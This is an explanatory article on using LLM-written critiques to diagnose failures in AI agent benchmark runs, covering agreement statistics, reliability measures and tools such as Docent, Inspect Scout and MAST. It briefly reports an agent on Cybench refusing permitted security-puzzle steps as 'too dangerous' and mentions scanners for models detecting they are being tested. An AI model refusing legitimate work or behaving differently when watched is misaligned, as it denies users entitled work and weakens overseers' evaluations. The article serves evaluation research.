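# Using LLM-written critiques to diagnose failures in AI agent runs: accuracy and validity

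## Agent runs, scores and written critiques

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a shop's order database. At each step, the model writes a message or calls a tool and reads the response, until it stops or hits a limit. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools and prompts and runs the loop. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that each have a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A run is one attempt at one task. Benchmark results are usually given as an outcome score, which is the share of runs that passed.

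A pass rate lets a developer compare two agents but gives almost no help in deciding what to fix. For that, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of a run, which takes a long time. When Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, had people go through 170 failed runs by hand, each run took between 20 and 24 minutes on average, or 62.5 hours in all. Many developers therefore give the transcript to another language model, called the judge, which writes a critique saying what was wrong at a step or in the run as a whole. A critique that names the cause of a failure is a diagnosis. How far people can rely on such diagnoses, and for which purposes, is an open question.

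### A refund that goes wrong

The following example is set in the simulated online shop from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where a language model plays the customer and the agent provides customer support. The agent has tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a written policy to follow. It must verify the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code. Before making any change, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

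The run below is invented, but it follows those rules. The customer has received two water bottles, a glass one for $48 and a steel one for $54, and asks to return the glass one.

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for an email address | The customer's address |
| 2 | Looked up the address | A user ID |
| 3 | Looked up the order, but left out the "#" at the start of its number | An error: order not found |
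| 4 | Looked up the order again, with the right number | Status "delivered"; credit card payment; glass bottle, 48 dollars; steel bottle, 54 dollars |
| 5 | Offered to take back "the water bottle" and refund 54 dollars to the credit card, and asked for a yes | The customer's yes |
| 6 | Called the return tool with the steel bottle's item number | Confirmation of the return |
| 7 | Told the customer that 54 dollars were on their way | The customer's thanks |
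| 8 | Said goodbye | End of the conversation |

The careless approval at step 5 is realistic. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who approved a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features.

The transcript of this run would contain more than the table. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs (here the policy and the customer's messages), its outputs (including any reasoning it wrote before acting), the tools' replies, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. The transcript differs from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer their flight is booked, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Step 7 of the refund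 run likewise reads like a success.

τ-bench scores the outcome. A program compares the final database with the one correct end state for the task, and checks that the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

In the refund run, the database lists the steel bottle for return but the correct end state lists the glass one, so r_action is 0 and the run fails. The score would also be 0 if the agent had refused to help or had returned both bottles. A run can also pass despite breaking the policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that returned the right bottle without asking the customer to confirm would still score 1.

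For the critique, take the set-up of Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, who had language models criticise runs in this same simulated shop, one step at a time. For each step the judge received the list of tools, the conversation so far and the agent's latest output. It did not see what happened next. It reasoned, wrote a short critique, and then chose a label for the type of error, or "none". At step 5 such a judge might write:

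> The customer wants to return the glass bottle, which cost 48 dollars. The agent offers 54 dollars, the price of the steel bottle, so it has picked the wrong item from the order.

That is a good critique, but it doesn't explain why the run failed, because a judge shown nothing after step 5 can't determine that it failed. Other judges are given the whole transcript and also name a cause.

### Four claims in a critique

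A critique can make up to four claims, and a reader who accepts the first few may not notice having accepted the rest:

- An error exists somewhere in the run.
- It is at step 5.
- It is an error because the agent picked the steel bottle instead of the glass one.
- It caused the run to fail.

Each can be right while the next is wrong. Suppose a judge notices that the wrong bottle is going back and blames step 7. The run does contain an error, but step 7 reports correctly what the tool had just done. Or suppose the judge flags step 5 and explains that the refund should have gone to a gift card. The place is right and the reason is wrong, because the policy allows the original credit card, and a developer who trusted the explanation would go off and rewrite a rule that was working. (Pisupati and colleagues gave their human annotators a separate label for critiques like this one.)

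Step 3 shows the difference between the third claim and the fourth. Leaving out the "#" was a mistake, the judge can point to the exact step, and the tool's error message makes the reason plain. But the agent corrected the mistake at step 4, and it had no further effect. Such mistakes are common. Barke and colleagues asked annotators to mark every failure in a run before picking out the critical one, from which the agent never recovered. The annotators marked 52 failures in 39 failed runs from the τ-bench shop. They marked 295 in 44 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that works with web pages and files. Each run has one critical failure, so 251 of those 295 were not critical.

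The causal claim is also harder to check than the others, because it concerns a run that hasn't happened, in which the agent picks the glass bottle at step 5. A transcript can make the claim very plausible, but testing it requires correcting that step and letting the agent continue from there.

Even the first claim depends on what counts as an error. Pisupati and colleagues prompted their judges to flag steps that were merely inefficient or unnecessary, which a judge looking only for broken rules would pass over. Step 6 could be a second error or the first one being carried out, and anyone counting errors has to decide which.

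### Precision and recall

Suppose careful readers have found 16 real errors in 20 failed refund runs. A judge reads the same runs and flags 10 steps, 8 of which are among those 16 errors.

Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that are flagged. If a judge flags 10 errors, 8 of them real, in a run that contains 16 real errors, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Neither figure means much alone, because a judge that flagged every step would have perfect recall but low precision. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.62 in this example.

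Precision takes much less work to measure than recall. Measuring precision only requires checking the 10 flagged steps, while measuring recall requires reading the unflagged steps to find the 8 errors that the judge missed. Pisupati and colleagues showed their annotators only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one step, and they acknowledge that this design favours precision over recall. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to sample the unflagged cases as well.

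### Agreement corrected for chance

Judging whether a critique is accurate requires knowing which errors are real. Researchers ask human annotators to identify them and, because annotators do not always agree, report how closely they agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two annotators gave the same answer, but two people answering at random would also agree some of the time.

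Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a small hypothetical case. Two obstetricians sort the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 of them abnormal and the other calls 9. They agree on 17, or 85%. Had each handed out labels at random, but at their own usual rate, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the recordings. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

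κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance disagreement from all annotators' pooled labels, adjusts for small samples, and works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. For the two obstetricians, alpha is also 0.69. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

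Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other, as is normal in agent runs, where most steps are fine. If two annotators check the same 100 steps and each flags 5, with only one flag in common, they agree on 92 steps, 91 of which neither flagged. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16, which reflects how little they agree on where the errors are.

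Raw agreement and kappa can differ just as widely in real data. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to medical records, and one item had 97% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.027 (in a version of kappa for several raters). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models as judges of medical text, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same dataset.

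So a kappa or an alpha shouldn't be compared directly with a percentage. Pisupati and colleagues report an alpha of 0.78 among their annotators, and they also report that the annotators accepted the location of about 88% of the errors flagged by the strongest judge. These figures don't show that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other, because the alpha is corrected for chance agreement, while the 88% is not and covers only steps that the judge flagged.

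### Accuracy and validity

A critique is accurate when it matches the reference label, which is the answer researchers score the judge against. That label may come from human annotators, another model, or an error the researchers planted themselves. A critique is valid for a given use when it supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

Accurate critiques can still lead to a false conclusion about how common each type of failure is. Suppose that in 100 failed refund runs, the agent picked the wrong item in 30 and forgot the customer's second request in another 30. An LLM judge catches 27 of the wrong items but only 9 of the forgotten requests, perhaps because an omission leaves no text to flag. Even if every critique is correct, a developer who tallies them will conclude that wrong items are three times as common as forgotten requests, when the two are equally common.

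A critique can also be useful when it is scored as wrong. If the reference label for the refund run is step 5 and the judge names step 6, a strict scorer marks the critique wrong, but the developer still learns that the agent confuses similar items in an order, which may be all they needed.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that divides validity into kinds, three of which apply fairly directly to critiques. A measurement has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. For example, the steps that a judge labels "reasoning error" should really be failures of reasoning. A measurement has content validity if it covers everything relevant, which the judge that overlooks forgotten requests does not do. A finding has external validity if it holds elsewhere, such as in a real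 shop where customers read the price before agreeing.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that the evidence required depends on the claim, how severe the errors are and whether they can be undone. That seems right for critiques. An LLM judge that is wrong a third of the time may be accurate enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read first, but far too inaccurate to support a published failure rate.

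### Three views

Researchers and developers disagree about what should follow a bare pass or fail. Some favor better numbers. Anthropic leans this way when it advises developers that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", though the same guide tells them to read transcripts regularly. Others want a model to read every run. Their main premise, that outcomes alone cannot show how or why an agent got its result, appears in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The strictest view accepts only diagnoses based on explicit checks, as in the system of Barke and colleagues, which tests each step against stated rules and logs every violation with its evidence before a judge names a cause. In the refund run, one such rule would be that the amount offered at step 5 must equal the price of the item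 the customer asked to return.

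## The case for outcome scores and more detailed numbers

The program that scores τ-bench costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and leaves little room for argument, because it checks facts such as whether the glass bottle is marked for return. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever a task allows it, and with language models where the task needs more flexibility. Coding benchmarks also grade with code. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, runs each project's tests on the agent's patch (its change to the code). The patch passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

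Checking the agent's route penalises valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee. Suppose a test for the refund task requires the agent to look up the customer by email address. An agent that asks for a name and zip code instead would fail this test, even though it follows the shop's policy just as well. Anthropic found tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid for this reason.

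The advice has limits. Some steps, such as verifying identity before a refund, matter in themselves, and Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent checks that the agent called the verification tool. An outcome check can also reject a good solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a policy loophole that served the customer better.

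### Partial credit and counts

τ-bench reduces its checks to a single pass or fail, but a developer could have a program report each check separately. In the refund run, the agent identified the customer, found the order and asked for confirmation before changing anything, then returned the wrong item. It met three of four subgoals, and the one it missed points to a problem with item selection. Anthropic advises giving partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

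Programs can also count events in the transcript. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, sorts failed runs by four signals: whether the final answer was valid, whether the agent kept calling tools after the first error, how many calls it then made, and a "call expansion ratio". In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept using tools intensively without recovering. In another 26.7%, it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. Models with similar accuracy failed in ways that need different fixes: GPT-4o often kept retrying, while Kimi-K2.6 more often explored too few tools. The exact percentages deserve less weight because the cut-offs were medians (such as three calls after the error), and other cut-offs would move runs between groups.

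Counts can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Fixed text-matching rules gave each step one of 13 codes, such as a clean edit, an edit that caused a syntax error, or a passing test. Earlier studies had linked long runs to failure. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, longer runs were more likely to succeed, which suggests that hard tasks had caused both the length and the failures. The agents' actions were more informative than run length, and agents that gathered context before editing and tested more succeeded more often. On one bug in the web framework Django, two agents with the same scaffold took 37 and 36 steps. The successful one made one edit, while the other produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

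### Repeated runs

Agents vary from run to run, so one run per task can't distinguish an agent that is unable to do the task from one that was unlucky. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report two measures. If ρ is the agent's chance of success on a single run of a task, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

pass^k = ρ^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it suits tools where one good answer is enough. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k runs succeed, and it suits agents that deal with customers.

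Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A has a 60% chance of passing each task, while Agent B always passes six of them and never passes the other four.

| | Average pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average hides a difference that changes what the developer should do next. Agent A can complete every task but needs to do so more consistently. Either Agent B lacks something that four tasks require, or those tasks are faulty. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores 0% on a task over many runs, the task is usually broken.

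Evaluators must compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Cubing Agent B's average instead would give the wrong answer, 0.22. Evaluators also have to estimate ρ, and using the observed pass rate in its place makes pass^k too high on average. The unbiased method calculates the share of k-run subsets that contain only passes. If an agent passed 6 of 10 runs, 20 of the 120 possible sets of 3 runs contain only passes, so the estimate is 20/120, or about 0.17.

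Repeating tasks is no substitute for having more of them. For M tasks, the variance of the average pass rate is

Var = (τ² + σ²) / M

where τ² is the variation in true success rates between tasks and σ² is the noise from running each task a limited number of times. Extra runs shrink only σ². Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct calculation gave 0.073.

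Milletarì and Kundu also used these measures to compare a model's results on about 500 business tasks before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, a form of training that rewards successful runs. In banking support, the model's average pass rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624, although its pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Across all the tasks, the improvement was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

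### Measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups borrowed from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
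| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, separation of successes from failures, Brier score (which combines both) |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the pass rate on a task. Agent A would score 0.04. Agent B would score 1, the maximum, even though it always fails four tasks, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy.

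Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and files. They ran each model five times per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, far less than accuracy. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Most handled tool faults well, yet many gave different results when the researchers reworded the instructions. A developer who sees this contrast can stop adding retry logic and work on how the agent interprets requests.

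Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation that the two safety measures depend on an LLM judge that reads the transcripts. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

### Hierarchical models of scores

Agent runs are expensive, so evaluators often have few results per task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits models in which runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to domains. Each model estimates all levels together and pulls the estimate for each group towards the average for the level above. This partial pooling stabilises estimates from small samples. The models are also Bayesian, so they combine prior assumptions with the data and return a range of plausible values for every estimate.

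In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers gives roughly 78%, mostly because the reasoning set is larger. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores, and its interval is wide enough to include both.

For agents, Luettgau and colleagues used GAIA, with ten runs per task for each model and setting. On most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time, and a standard binomial model handles that pattern badly. They therefore gave each task its own success rate θ:

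passes ~ Binomial(n, θ), with θ drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + difficulty + γ × reasoning effort + task

Each term on the second line shifts the expected success rate up or down. The coefficient γ measures how much extra reasoning helps each model at each difficulty level. A developer can use it to judge whether a larger reasoning budget would reduce failures on hard tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that estimates of this effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

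### Predicting and locating failures

If numeric profiles capture why agents fail, they should predict failures on tasks the agent hasn't tried. The usual starting point is item response theory, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT. It places agents and tasks on one scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The agent has a 50% chance of solving the task when the two are equal. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted this model to 250 security tasks and estimated that 66 of them had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability.

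Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, make the strongest claim that scores can explain failures. They rate each question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and estimate a model's abilities on the same scales. For example, if a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0), they would expect the model to fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than comparison methods that used text embeddings or fine-tuned models, especially on new benchmarks. But the models only answered questions, without using tools or carrying out long runs.

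Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on agents in *Agent Psychometrics*. They split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, and estimated each task's difficulty from its description, code, tests and reference solution. They then hid some results, tried to predict them, and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5.

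| Hidden results | Baseline | Best prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New pairings of known models and scaffolds, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| An entire new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |

The baselines use average success rates, and the upper bound comes from a model that saw the hidden results. Prediction works very well for new pairings and much less well for a new benchmark. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are predictive and can't establish what makes a task difficult. A prediction also doesn't locate the failure within a run. Such a model might learn that orders with two similar items are hard, but it would have no information about step 5.

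Developers can use numbers to locate a failure if they run the agent more times. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts the agent from successive points in a failed run and records how often it goes on to succeed. In the refund example, restarts after step 4 would often succeed and restarts after step 6 almost never would, so the decisive mistake was at step 5 or 6. In 47 coding runs, with a median length of 75 steps, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. The method doesn't need a judge, but it does need many restarts. In 13 of the runs, it took 32 or more at each end of the estimated interval. It also doesn't explain why the run failed at that point.

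### What nobody thought to count

Every measure so far covers only what someone thought to count, as supporters of numbers concede. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, even though the tasks needed only small changes to one file and human annotators had rated them as taking under an hour. They used 90 numeric features to compare these with 25 similar tasks that every agent solved. The size of the fix did not differ significantly between the two groups. The groups did differ in how much their tests required, but not when the comparison was limited to the simplest fixes.

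So the researchers read the transcripts. The best agents had found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10, but they didn't know enough about the domain or how the software's parts fitted together. One task involved a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens, saves the doubled value, and doubles it again when it reloads the figure. None of the 90 features captured that. Anthropic likewise doesn't accept scores until someone has read some of the transcripts, which sometimes show that the score was wrong.

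Supporters of outcome scores reply that unchecked critiques aren't measurements either. A pass rate has a standard error, and another team can rerun the test. If 30 of 100 critiques list "wrong item" as the cause of failure, but nobody has checked the critiques against known errors, that count could reflect the agent's habits or the judge's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores, which it describes as common practice. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a framework for testing the reliability of LLM graders in the same analysis that uses their grades.

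This reply is convincing against failure rates tallied from unchecked critiques, and it applies equally to numbers from a judge, including the safety scores of Rabanser and colleagues. It is less convincing against a developer who treats a critique as a lead, changes the agent and reruns the tests.

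## The case for having a language model read and critique every run

Developers who use critiques as leads reason that the transcript already contains the information they need to fix an agent. The refund agent scored 0 because it quoted the price of the steel bottle, which anyone can see by reading step 5 of its run. But people can't read transcripts as fast as agents produce them. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. At the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators, reading the 9,374 coding runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A language model can read many runs at once.

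Transluce's tool for reading and critiquing runs, Docent, is used by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, among others. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) present it in *Introducing Docent* as a way to find broken tasks and scaffold faults within minutes. In their demonstration on InterCode, a benchmark used to assess cyber risk, Docent showed that the agent kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score partly reflected the test environment.

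A coding agent that analyses transcripts may parse the data wrongly or pick examples that support its conclusion, and Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such mistakes aren't visible in the final report. The people who build these systems therefore put much of their design work into letting a person check what the judge did.

### Docent

A Docent user asks a coding agent such as Claude Code a question, for example "Why does my refund agent fail?" The coding agent then writes a short program, called an analysis plan, with two kinds of steps. Query steps select and group runs using exact database commands, without a language model. Reading steps send the selected material to a judge. The user can inspect the plan and approve each reading step before it runs.

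Applied to the refund agent, the example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* would go like this:

1. A query selects 100 failed runs.
2. A small, cheap model reads each transcript separately and writes one or two sentences about any mistakes, which takes 100 calls.
3. A query gathers the 100 notes into one list.
4. A stronger model reads the whole list in one call and sorts the notes into 5 to 10 categories.

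The resulting categories may be too broad to act on. If so, the user can have Docent cluster again within the largest ones until each category is common enough to matter and specific enough to suggest a fix. For example, "misread the order" might split into "confused two items of the same type" and "overlooked the payment method".

To find out how common one of these behaviours is, the user writes a rubric, an explicit procedure for deciding whether a run shows it. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes this as turning vague descriptions into concrete rubrics. For the refund agent, "careless about items" might become the question "If the order contains several items that fit the customer's description, does the agent confirm which one the customer means?" A judge then applies the rubric to every run, and people can label some of the runs themselves to check whether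 the judge agrees with them.

Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, but a reading step can cite only what was in its own prompt. In the refund plan, the model that forms the categories is given the 100 notes but none of the transcripts, so a reader who doubts a category has to trace it back to a note and then to the run. If the model that wrote the note misread the run, its mistake carries over into the category.

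Transluce's *Best Practices* also warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a valid one. Direct comparisons are useful for proposing hypotheses but not for confirming them. Transluce advises users to have the judge measure something in each run separately, such as the time an agent spent exploring files before editing, and to look at the resulting chart themselves.

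### Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, suits users who already know what they are looking for. Its basic unit is the scanner, a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools.

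Some scanners only search a transcript for words, while others ask a judge model a question about it, such as whether a faulty environment stopped the agent from finishing. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes how the second kind works. The scanner numbers the transcript's messages and sends them to the judge with the question. The judge answers in a set form (yes or no, a number, or a category) and cites message numbers in its explanation. Scout stores the answer and explanation with links to the cited messages.

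Dubois and colleagues recommend citations because judges sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript. Requiring judges to cite the passage reduces these false claims and shows a reviewer where to look. A critique can still cite the right message and give the wrong reason, as the mistaken gift-card critique of step 5 would.

Dubois and colleagues also describe how they built a scanner themselves. An agent had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. They read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent had declined important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A word search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few of these refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. The researchers therefore gave a judge four categories:

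- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the puzzle.
- Partial refusal: it refuses at some point but still makes real progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the puzzle without saying so.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never makes an attempt.

The judge had to read whole runs, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried the scanner on 10 transcripts and then 10 more, and found that the judge sometimes carried on solving the puzzle instead of grading the run. They changed the prompt to make the judge's role clear. (Scout can also compare a scanner's answers with human labels.)

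*Transect* (2026) adapts Scout to very long runs, such as AI research tasks. The user defines categories of activity, and a judge labels the transcript with them. Transect combines these labels with recorded events, such as messages from a human operator, into an outline of the run, with each entry linked to its source. A reviewer can then go straight to the relevant part.

### Agentic CLEAR

Agentic CLEAR, from IBM, needs neither a specific question nor a list of categories. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, have a judge assess each run in three ways:

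- **By step.** The judge reads the input and output of each model call, writes a critique and gives a score.
- **As a whole.** It reads the complete run and critiques how the agent worked and what it delivered.
- **By rubric.** It lists what the task requires, working only from the task description, then checks the run against that list.

A second stage groups the critiques into recurring issues for the whole system and for each component, such as a planner. Each issue links to the steps or runs it came from. For an agent that operates simulated apps, the system-wide list included unfinished tasks. The planner's list showed that this problem began with the planner, which often omitted the final action, such as sending the email.

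Yehudai and colleagues tested whether the judge's scores predicted which runs had succeeded. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) for five of their seven settings, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Tasks and agent's model | Average of step scores | Whole-run score | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (simulated apps), GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
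| GAIA, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| τ²-bench airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Whole-run scores beat averaged step scores in all seven settings with this judge. But on the airline tasks, which most resemble the refund example, no method did much better than guessing. The researchers traced part of the problem to the rubrics. In many of these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse. A rubric based only on the customer's request rewards the agent for complying, so having a judge read every run helps little if it relies on such a rubric to decide what is correct.

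Yehudai and colleagues also compared the issues with TRAIL, a collection of runs in which people had labelled the errors. They matched each issue to TRAIL's categories and checked whether it appeared in the same runs as the human labels. Averaged over 12 categories, the F1 score was 0.46, compared with 0.20 for a method that always predicted the four most common categories. When every label counted equally, the scores were closer, at 0.50 and 0.46, so most of the advantage came from rarer errors. Yehudai and colleagues call the alignment with human labels strong. That seems generous, because the higher score in each comparison includes partial matches between issues and categories, and they tested only whether an error occurred somewhere in the run.

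### AgentDiagnose

*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to score four abilities of web-browsing agents and the quality of the task itself, and counts all five as competencies. It tests the judge by measuring how closely its scores correlate with those student volunteers gave 30 runs using the same criteria.

| Competency | What the judge looks for | Correlation with human scores |
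|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | Splits the task into manageable parts | 0.78 |
| Observation reading | Finds the right information on a page | 0.62 |
| Self-verification | Checks its actions against the goal | 0.56 |
| Objective quality | The task is clear and can be acted on | 0.54 |
| Backtracking and exploration | Leaves a wrong path and tries another | 0.39 |

The overall correlation of 0.57 means the judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the human scores. The correlations for single competencies are imprecise because there were only 30 runs. For example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.39 is roughly 0.03 to 0.66. A correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too generous, because a judge that scored every run one point too high could still correlate perfectly with the human scores.

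The refund agent would presumably score poorly on observation reading, so the developer would know which ability to work on, but not that two similar bottles caused the confusion. AgentDiagnose works better for choosing which runs to open. It displays each run as a timeline of the pages visited, and one failed run stood out because the agent kept looping between a login page and a search page.

Developers can also use the scores to select training data. Ou and colleagues trained a small model on the best 6,000 of 46,000 example runs, and it completed 8.7% of a set of web tasks, compared with 7.8% when trained on all the examples.

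### MAST and fixed categories

Agentic CLEAR derives its categories from the runs at hand. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, supplies them in advance. Researchers at UC Berkeley built it for systems in which several agents work together, using more than 200 tasks and seven popular frameworks. Six expert annotators took part. They read transcripts and grouped the failures they saw, labelled runs independently, and revised the definitions where their labels disagreed. The final version has 14 failure modes in three groups:

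- **Specification issues**, such as disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps or losing the conversation history.
- **Misalignment between agents**, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input.
- **Task verification**, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The researchers then gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples, and its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77. The annotators' 0.88 comes from a process designed to improve agreement, so people using the definitions for the first time may agree less.

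A fixed list of failure modes lets developers compare different agents, or one agent before and after a change. But a failure mode can be common in failed runs without explaining why they failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the label "incorrect verification" appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% and 14%. Developers who read only the failed runs would overestimate how much the label explains, especially for GPT-OSS-120B.

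Fixed categories also fit some systems badly. MAST's builders studied agents that share a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) examined agents that each keep a private context. Three of MAST's failure modes, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in teams with private contexts. Some of the failures that do arise there, such as "undiscovered capability", have no equivalent in MAST.

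### Whole runs or single steps

A judge that reads one step at a time can give each step its full attention, but this costs far more. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens. A single pass through the transcript takes 100,000 tokens. Judging every step together with everything before it takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, about 25 times as many. (Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the bill needn't rise by as much.)

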